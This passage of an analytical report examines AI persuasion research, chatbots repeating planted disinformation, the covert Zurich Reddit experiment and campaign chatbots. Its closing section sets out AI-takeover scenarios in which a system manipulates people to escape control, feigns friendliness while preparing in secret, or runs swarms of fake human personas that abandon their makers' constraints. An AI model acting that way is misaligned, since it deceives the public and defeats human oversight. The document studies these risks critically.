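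An operator who gets a claim into chatbots' answers does not need followers. This became a concern in 2025 because of the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites seemed to have few human readers but published millions of articles a year, and some researchers concluded that the sites existed partly to get their content into AI systems.

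Two audits tested whether chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network, with very different results. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked ten chatbots about 15 of these claims and reported in March 2025 that they repeated them about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and published their results in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was disputed.

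The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests to write false stories, which few ordinary users would send. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly on obscure subjects where reliable outlets had published little. They therefore attributed the problem more to these gaps, known as data voids, than to deliberate manipulation of the models. Both audits measured chatbots' replies to the researchers' questions, so neither could show how often real users received false answers or believed them.

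Data voids also open up when a story is new, as happened in the Texas Senate race. The fake videos that researchers traced to Storm-1516 in October 2026 showed a man who claimed to be a former pupil and accused Talarico of sexual abuse. They appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that by the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when NewsGuard asked whether Talarico had faced one. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention it.

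In 2024 Storm-1516 had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Brandt thinks the group may have benefited from the chatbots this time without targeting them. In September both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and let it reach a much broader audience than social media could. The first point is plausible, because people pay more attention to a reply they asked for than to most posts, and the reply appears to come from a neutral source. The second point has less support. X displayed the video's view count, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the chatbots. Most people who asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse had probably already heard the claim, so a false answer would have confirmed the rumour for them,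 not introduced it.

Talarico won, but the result does not show what effect the video or Paxton's adverts had. Only Google and Microsoft could say how many people received the false answer, and neither responded to NewsGuard's request for comment.

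## Controlled experiments on how well AI persuades

Researchers who test AI persuasion pay people online to take part, which gives them the audience that most influence operations lacked. They ask participants for their opinion on some question, then randomly assign each person to a group. Some read an AI-written text or talk with a chatbot that argues for one side. The control group gets no message or chats with an AI about something neutral. Everyone then gives an opinion again, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the persuasive effect. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in whether an AI tried to persuade them.

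Researchers report persuasive effects in percentage points, but they measure them in two ways. Some count the share of people who agree with a statement, so a ten-point effect means that about one more person in ten agrees. Others ask people to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare the averages, so a ten-point effect could come from everyone moving a little, with hardly anyone changing sides.

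### Reading propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest experiments on AI persuasion, and the one closest to what influence operations do. It used six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. For each article, the researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, a sentence or two containing the main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics. As a control, they also said whether they agreed with the main claims of the other four, without reading about them.

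Of the people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claims, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda. Agreement reached 52.7 per cent when the researchers edited GPT-3's instructions and counted only the best of its three articles on each topic. That figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because the researchers chose the best articles by how readers had responded, which also favours articles that scored well by chance.

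The effects are very large, partly because the topics were unfamiliar. Few Americans probably had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico, so someone who has just read an article saying so may agree for lack of other information. But AI-written text can also change people's views on subjects they know. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which messages from openly available models changed attitudes to policies as divisive as a ban on assault weapons. Wack and colleagues found that articles from a live operation persuaded readers about equally well before and after it adopted AI.

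### Reading compared with talking

Most AI-assisted operations published fixed text, whereas a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in the largest study of AI persuasion so far, with 76,977 British adults. Some participants read a 200-word message, and others talked with a model. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

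On a scale from 0 to 100, conversation moved people 2.9 points further than a written message did when the model was GPT-4o, and 3.6 points further when it was GPT-4.5. The researchers also give these gains as proportions, 41 and 52 per cent, from which the effect of the written message follows:

GPT-4o: 2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

GPT-4.5: 3.60 / 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points

Reading a short text had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so an operation that only posts text keeps most of the persuasive power it would get from conversations.

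However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages that engaged people interactively were "not clearly more persuasive than a generic message", and neither were messages tailored to the reader. The British study's result on conversation deserves more weight because that study was much larger, and a smaller study can easily miss a gap of three points.

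Tailoring is a separate question, and one where the evidence has weakened. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 Americans debated a set topic for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. There was no group that didn't debate, so the study compares AI with human opponents and gives no effect in percentage points. Participants who faced GPT-4 with the six facts had 81 per cent higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than those who faced a person without them. Odds are hard to picture, but they convert to a probability:

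1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

When GPT-4 had personal facts about the participant, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in about 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did not differ significantly from a human. In every condition except the one with a personalised AI, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position, towards the side the researchers had told them to defend. Arguing for a position seems to have strengthened participants' belief in it, which makes this a harder test of persuasion than a chat in which they only have to listen.

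The paper originally reported that GPT-4 with personal facts was also more persuasive than GPT-4 without them. In their September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attributed that result to a calculation error. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07), so the study doesn't show that personal information made the AI more persuasive. In the British study, three ways of personalising a chatbot's arguments produced an average gain of 0.4 points. If the gain is this small outside experiments, the psychological profiles that GoLaxy advertised would add little to its propaganda, although GoLaxy may have known far more about its targets than these researchers knew about their participants.

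### What made the chatbots persuasive

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points. Changes in post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learnt to predict text, could matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points.

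The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They built a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far each possible reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The larger commercial models gained less than one point.

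An operator could use the same method without any developer seeing it. But the researchers trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they knew people's opinions before and after. An operation without an audience can't collect such data from its own posts, so it would have to pay participants, as the researchers did.

The prompt also affected how persuasive a model was. The researchers tried eight, and the best one told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

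The models were most persuasive when they were least accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims passed an automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims passed when it was prompted to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model that produces many claims quickly probably just gets more of them wrong.

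To estimate an upper limit, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

### Choosing a candidate

People are easier to persuade on policy questions than in elections, because many have never thought much about a given policy. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), participants in three countries talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

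| Election | Participants | Gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 points |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because there was no neutral group. Each is the gap between people who talked to a chatbot promoting one candidate and people who talked to a chatbot promoting the rival. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap, or 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more in many cases in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, but among voters who began on the other side.

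The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. A pro-Harris conversation raised the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris by 3.1 points compared with a pro-Trump one. In Canada the corresponding effects were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. Chatbots told to avoid facts were less persuasive here too, with the gap in candidate preference falling to about 4 points in Canada and 2 points in Poland.

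David Rand, a senior member of both this team and the British one, told Scientific American that the findings contradict the usual view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. The Canadian and Polish results support him, but the American result fits the usual view better. Most Americans had formed an opinion of Trump long before the experiment.

A smaller test by the same team, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise certain psychedelic drugs, shows how much prior opinion matters. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those whom the AI urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those it urged to vote no. That is about eight times the gap for Harris and Trump. The sample was small, but even the lower end of the confidence interval, 17 points, is far above the presidential result.

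### AI against practised persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the latest large study, tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. It compared several commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of human persuaders. The researchers did not tell the 6,923 listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the control group discussed a neutral subject with a chatbot.

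| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them former world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made more claims and wrote longer messages, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

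Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each one, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models seem to have won by saying more in the same time rather than through special insight into the listener. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

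The researchers then tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising funds for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. Measuring donations was important because other research had found that a message's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on actions. But participants were giving away at most a pound they had only just received, which is very different from changing how they vote or how much they regularly donate.

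### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

The 2026 study followed people for longer, questioning 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

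All of these measurements concern conversations. Goldstein and colleagues surveyed people immediately after they had read an article, so their study doesn't show how long the effects of written propaganda last. No one has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. An effect that fades within months still lasts long enough for an operator who reaches voters a week before polling day.

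### Whether weak persuasion explains the low reach

The experiments contradict the central claim of the weak-persuasion explanation for people who read the content. In 2021, GPT-3 could already change readers' beliefs about obscure subjects, and by 2025 a single short text from newer models moved opinions on ordinary political issues by about 7 points.

None of the experiments measured whether readers would pass the content on. Dense factual arguments were the most persuasive in them, while the most widely shared item in OpenAI's October 2024 report was a joke about an incompetent Russian troll.

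The researchers also tested better material than most of what the operators posted. The experiments included a chatbot that made 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, whereas the operators' posts included a fake account's reply of "hahaha" to its own meme. Many of the operations' comments may well have been unpersuasive, but that was because of what the operators asked the AI to write. Their articles were more like the material in the experiments.

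The effects in these experiments are probably larger than they would be elsewhere, partly because participants heard from only one side. Lin and colleagues' design suggests that if two equally good chatbots argued opposite sides to the same voter, their effects should roughly cancel out. According to Nature Asia, participants in that study also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would recur in a real campaign.

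Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported opinions, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such politeness should not last for months. That is a fair reply for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 points was a genuine change of opinion.

Experiments and real operations also differ in how suspicious readers are. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who believed a common economic misconception talked with ChatGPT, which argued for the view that most economists hold. ChatGPT was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. Readers of Doppelganger's posts often called its accounts bots, and they probably didn't consider the posts as patiently as participants consider what a researcher's chatbot tells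 them.

Even without these reservations, effects of this size would not be noticeable at the reach most operations had. Suppose all 57 views of Fish Food's least-viewed tweet came from different people who read it as carefully as paid study participants, and it worked as well as a 200-word message from GPT-4.5. Each reader's opinion would have moved by about 7 points. The total, about 400 points, is equivalent to four people moving from one end of the scale to the other.

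For operations that do find an audience, the main uncertainty is how much attention viewers give the posts. If only one viewer in a hundred gave a post as much attention as a paid participant does, a 7-point effect on readers would average 0.07 points across everyone who saw it.

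## Field trials and estimates of cost per person persuaded

Outside experiments, a persuader has to find people and get them to pay attention, which can cost far more than making the argument. Few researchers have measured that step.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that convinces them to reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that posed as ordinary users.

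An anonymous draft of their results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the researchers skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three groups. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the poster's earlier contributions. In the third, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on replies that had won deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose which one to post.

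| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2–3% |

Personal details made almost no difference, as in the controlled experiments. The accounts also collected over 10,000 points of "comment karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, or about ten for each post they answered. Most AI-assisted influence operations got far less response from new accounts. On this forum, however, a new account doesn't need followers, because the person it targets is waiting for replies.

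The researchers did not ask anyone for consent. Their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm.

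Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee and that the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers then chose not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The figures have not been peer reviewed, and outsiders can't recalculate them. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments, but it does not show which group each comment belonged to (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). The size of the experiment is also unclear. The draft covers 1,061 posts, the archive has 1,532 comments, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783.

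The researchers also left out every post later deleted, which reduced their 1,061 posts to 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the bots won roughly 70 deltas on those 478 posts. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the success rate would be about 7 per cent (70/1,061), still more than twice the human rate. The deletions therefore probably don't explain the whole gap.

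The human baseline is a bigger problem. It includes replies from anyone who chose to answer, however little effort they made, while the bots posted the best of 16 attempts. People may also have answered the kinds of posts that the bots skipped. It would have been fairer to pay skilled people to answer a random selection of the same posts.

Some of the bots' success may have come from false claims about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. A covert operator would lie too, so in this respect the experiment is closer to a real operation than a survey is. But it can't show how persuasive the arguments would have been without the false claims.

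According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Both may be true, since a platform can see account data that its users can't.

A delta is also easier to win than a vote. In one exchange that the researchers reprinted, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. Another user replied that this would cause resentment among teachers, and won a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. The poster may well have gone on supporting higher pay. Nobody questioned the posters again later. People who ask strangers to change their minds are also probably more open to persuasion than most. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI can out-argue ordinary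 forum users before an audience that wants an argument, and almost no evidence about how it would do with other audiences.

### The cost of starting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading people who hadn't asked for an argument. They followed the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it.

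To measure acceptance, they ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 Americans. Some participants talked to a Claude chatbot about a policy, such as whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a video about the same policy, either a teacher's three-minute personal account or a real campaign advert, depending on the experiment. The chatbot and the videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

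Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, suggests that participants may have seen the chatbot as more neutral because they knew it was part of a scientific study. A chatbot that posed as a human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI, so the AI label seems to have mattered little, but participants still knew they were in a study.

To measure reception, Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people for conversations. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. In a second campaign they offered a $1 reward, and in a third estimate they used Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Each conversation cost only about $0.05 to generate. They then assumed that it would have the same lasting 5-point effect as in the survey:

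cost per person persuaded = cost per conversation / lasting effect

For the first Meta campaign, this gives $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

They compared this with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would survive real viewers' lower attention. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, which cut the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05.

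| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advert with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of these assumptions. If the adverts kept 14 per cent of their survey effect, as the median expert expected, they would cost about $7 per person persuaded (0.05 / 0.007). If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent, it would cost between about $340 and $530. That probably overstates the chatbot's cost, because someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and that people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing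 to engage than those who came through Meta. It is therefore uncertain which method is cheaper, and it may well be the adverts.

Their conclusion about scale depends less on these assumptions. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. In the Meta campaign with the reward, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them (about 0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. If 130 million adults saw the same advert and responded at that rate, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and about 57,000 would change their view. Chen and colleagues think that may be an upper limit, because a university ran the advert and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

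For every person who saw the Meta advert, the average effect was:

73 / 8,253 × 5 points ≈ 0.044 points

The assumed effect of the YouTube advert was almost the same as the chatbot's, at 0.05 points, but it was spread over everyone who watched, while nearly all of the chatbot's effect came from fewer than one in a hundred people. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people used them.

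Chatbots have since become better at persuading the people who talk to them, the step that was already working. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points immediately after the conversation, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9 points, though the video's figure was adjusted from an earlier study. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the cost of persuading someone through the first Meta campaign would fall from $74 to about $49, but more than 99 per cent of the people who saw the advert would still ignore it.

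### Changing opinions and changing votes

Chen and colleagues refer to persuaded voters in their estimates, but they measured support for policies. Someone who comes to favour lower tuition fees for immigrants may still vote as before.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns had contacted some voters and not others. They found an average effect of zero on votes for candidates in general elections. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

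This is among the best evidence for the weak-persuasion explanation, at least for choices between candidates. The nine experiments involved personal contact, so a lack of exposure can't easily account for the result. Consistent with this, survey experiments found smaller effects on the American presidential race than on policies. But the result may not hold for every question an influence operation might raise, since people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar subjects.

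Kalla and Broockman found exceptions. Contact could change votes if a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Contact long before election day could also work, but its effect tended to fade. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), they describe how the canvassing organisation Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition.

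An AI system that talks to many voters could help a campaign find such people. Firms that sell political chatbots already advertise them as a way to collect information from voters. But a campaign can know what worries voters without knowing whose votes will change, and Working America needed experiments to find that out.

### Campaign chatbots in 2026

American campaigns began using chatbots at scale in 2026, and their figures give another measure of how many people respond. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering a virtual assistant that would answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 people replied, or about 0.9 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret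 News (2026) reported that the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

Vector Political, another firm, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, as Javaid (2026) reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. That is about one conversation per 100 texts, close to the rate in both Wisconsin and the Meta trial. The firm also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people responded to its texts. This rate may be higher because the firm sent several texts to each person or did not count every reply as a conversation. These are the firm's own sales claims, and nobody has checked them independently.

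Better models may not raise the response rate much. In nearly all cases a human writes the opening text, so the chatbot's skill matters only after the voter has answered. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. She thought AI was a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate".

Taylor won easily, but the Wisconsin figures include no control group, so they don't show whether the chatbot gained her any votes. If it moved the people who replied by 5 points, a generous assumption for a choice between candidates, it gained her about 500 votes.

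Even a large trial could miss an effect of this size. If Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters and everyone had later said how they voted, the expected difference between the halves would be about 0.045 points, with a standard error of √(0.25/550,000 + 0.25/550,000), or about 0.1 points. In a better trial, people who replied would be randomly assigned to either the campaign's chatbot or one that talked about something else. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error would be one point, and a 5-point effect would be easy to detect.

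Other 2026 studies measured real behaviour, but among recruited participants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI persuaded British participants to sign genuine petitions, and Hackenburg and colleagues got participants to donate to charity. In the weeks around the November 2024 vote, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that gave Californians information about the measures on their ballots. It helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on which way they voted. They had built it to inform people, so the study doesn't test the effect of a chatbot that tries to persuade.

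### Reach and persuasion in a worked example

The figures below are illustrative and compare a post by an influence operation with an assistant that people already use. "Points" means the share of people in each conversation group who change their view.

| | Post that leads to a chatbot | Existing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 50,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share who discuss politics with it | 2% | 1% |
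| Persuasive effect | 5 points | 1 point |
| People who change their view | 50 | 10,000 |

The assistant changes 200 times as many minds, although it is only a fifth as persuasive and a smaller share of its users discuss politics:

2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 200

Exposure matters most in this comparison. The post is limited mainly by how few people start a conversation, since only 1,000 of the 50,000 who see it do. Doubling the persuasive effect would persuade only 50 more people. Even if everyone who saw the post talked to the chatbot, it would change 2,500 minds, and it would also need a 20-point effect to match the assistant.

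The 2 per cent figure is also optimistic. At the 0.9 per cent seen in Wisconsin and on Meta, the post would change about 22 minds. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a Facebook field experiment in which only about 0.25 per cent of users even clicked to expand a post. At that rate, the post would change about six minds.

The assistant's figures are less extreme than they may look. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Surveys cited in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* found that 10 to 15 per cent of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections, so 1 per cent may be too low during a campaign. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people brought up politics more often once an American presidential result was known, including outside the United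 States.

Persuasiveness matters much more for the assistant than for the post, because each extra percentage point of effect adds 10,000 people rather than ten. In the first Meta trial, advertising accounted for about 99 per cent of the cost of a conversation, and an assistant that people already use doesn't need that advertising. If a conversation cost $0.05 to generate, the cost per person persuaded would be about $5, even with an effect of only one percentage point.

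The figure of 10,000 is based on the assistant arguing for the same side in all one million conversations. An influence operator with an ordinary account can't arrange that, but whoever controls the assistant might.

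## What an AI takeover by manipulation would require

Some writers who worry that an AI system could gain power by manipulating people imagine thousands of fake citizens posting online, while others imagine the system talking one engineer into unlocking something. Influence operations are good evidence about the first scenario but almost no evidence about the second.

### The scenarios

The best-known version of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, he lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI would use to escape human control, win support and steer people towards doing what it wants. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning, hacking, developing technology and making money.

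Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A chatbot that changes opinions a few points more than coached debaters do is far below that level. In his outline of a takeover, persuasion also happens early and mostly in private. The system improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, escapes if it needs to, and only then acts openly, without ever having to win an election.

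Much weaker AI could still do damage, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post he labelled as speculation. The tools he discussed include chatbots, the feeds that choose what people read, and software that coaches a human persuader. He expected them to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that public reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. In his account, this would make society slower to notice and solve problems with AI, which would make a takeover more likely even if it happened by means other than persuasion.

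The most recent scenario is closer to the influence operations. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* with Bostrom among its 22 authors, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that pose as people. They define a malicious swarm as agents that keep lasting identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, compare a swarm to a "coordinated social organism" rather than a megaphone. A human adversary usually owns the swarm, though Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also consider agents that develop their own norms and abandon their makers' constraints.

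The manipulator in these texts is sometimes an AI system that wants power for itself and sometimes a person using AI. Either way, it needs someone's cooperation, and the scenarios differ mainly in whose cooperation it needs. The table sets out four routes.

| Route | Audience needed | Source of distribution | Did influence operations test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaying the public through posts | Millions of people, probably more than once | Accounts with followers, adverts, news outlets | Closely, but with people in charge |
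| Swaying the users of an assistant | People who already consult it | The assistant itself | No, though some operators got false claims into chatbots' answers |
| Winning over well-placed people | One person to a few dozen | Email, work systems, private conversation | Little, and outsiders could not see the results |
| Hiring or deceiving helpers | As many as the job needs | Job offers, forged instructions, payment | In part, with people as managers |

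### Posts to the public

Influence operations take this route. States and firms with real incentives have spent years trying it with capable models, and most reached few people. That is direct evidence against the version of the scenario in which a system wins over the public just by posting well-written text.

The main gap in the test is that people decided what to post and when. Schroeder and colleagues think this matters a great deal. They say AI could help to overcome limits of cost, pace and experimentation. Their example of these limits is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions.

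Those may not have been the limits that mattered, because the agency's posts mostly reached a small group who already agreed with them. With cheaper labour, it would have sent more posts to the same readers. A swarm of AI agents would have to reach other people, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could map social networks, join vulnerable communities, adopt their slang and stay for years. Few of the operators in OpenAI's reports were patient enough to try this, so their failures are weak evidence about whether it would work.

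Schroeder and colleagues also expect that swarms with enough feedback could run millions of small experiments and copy whatever does best. The feedback has to come from an audience. Suppose 1 per cent of viewers react to one version of a post and 1.2 per cent to another. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of views each version needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.002² ≈ 43,500

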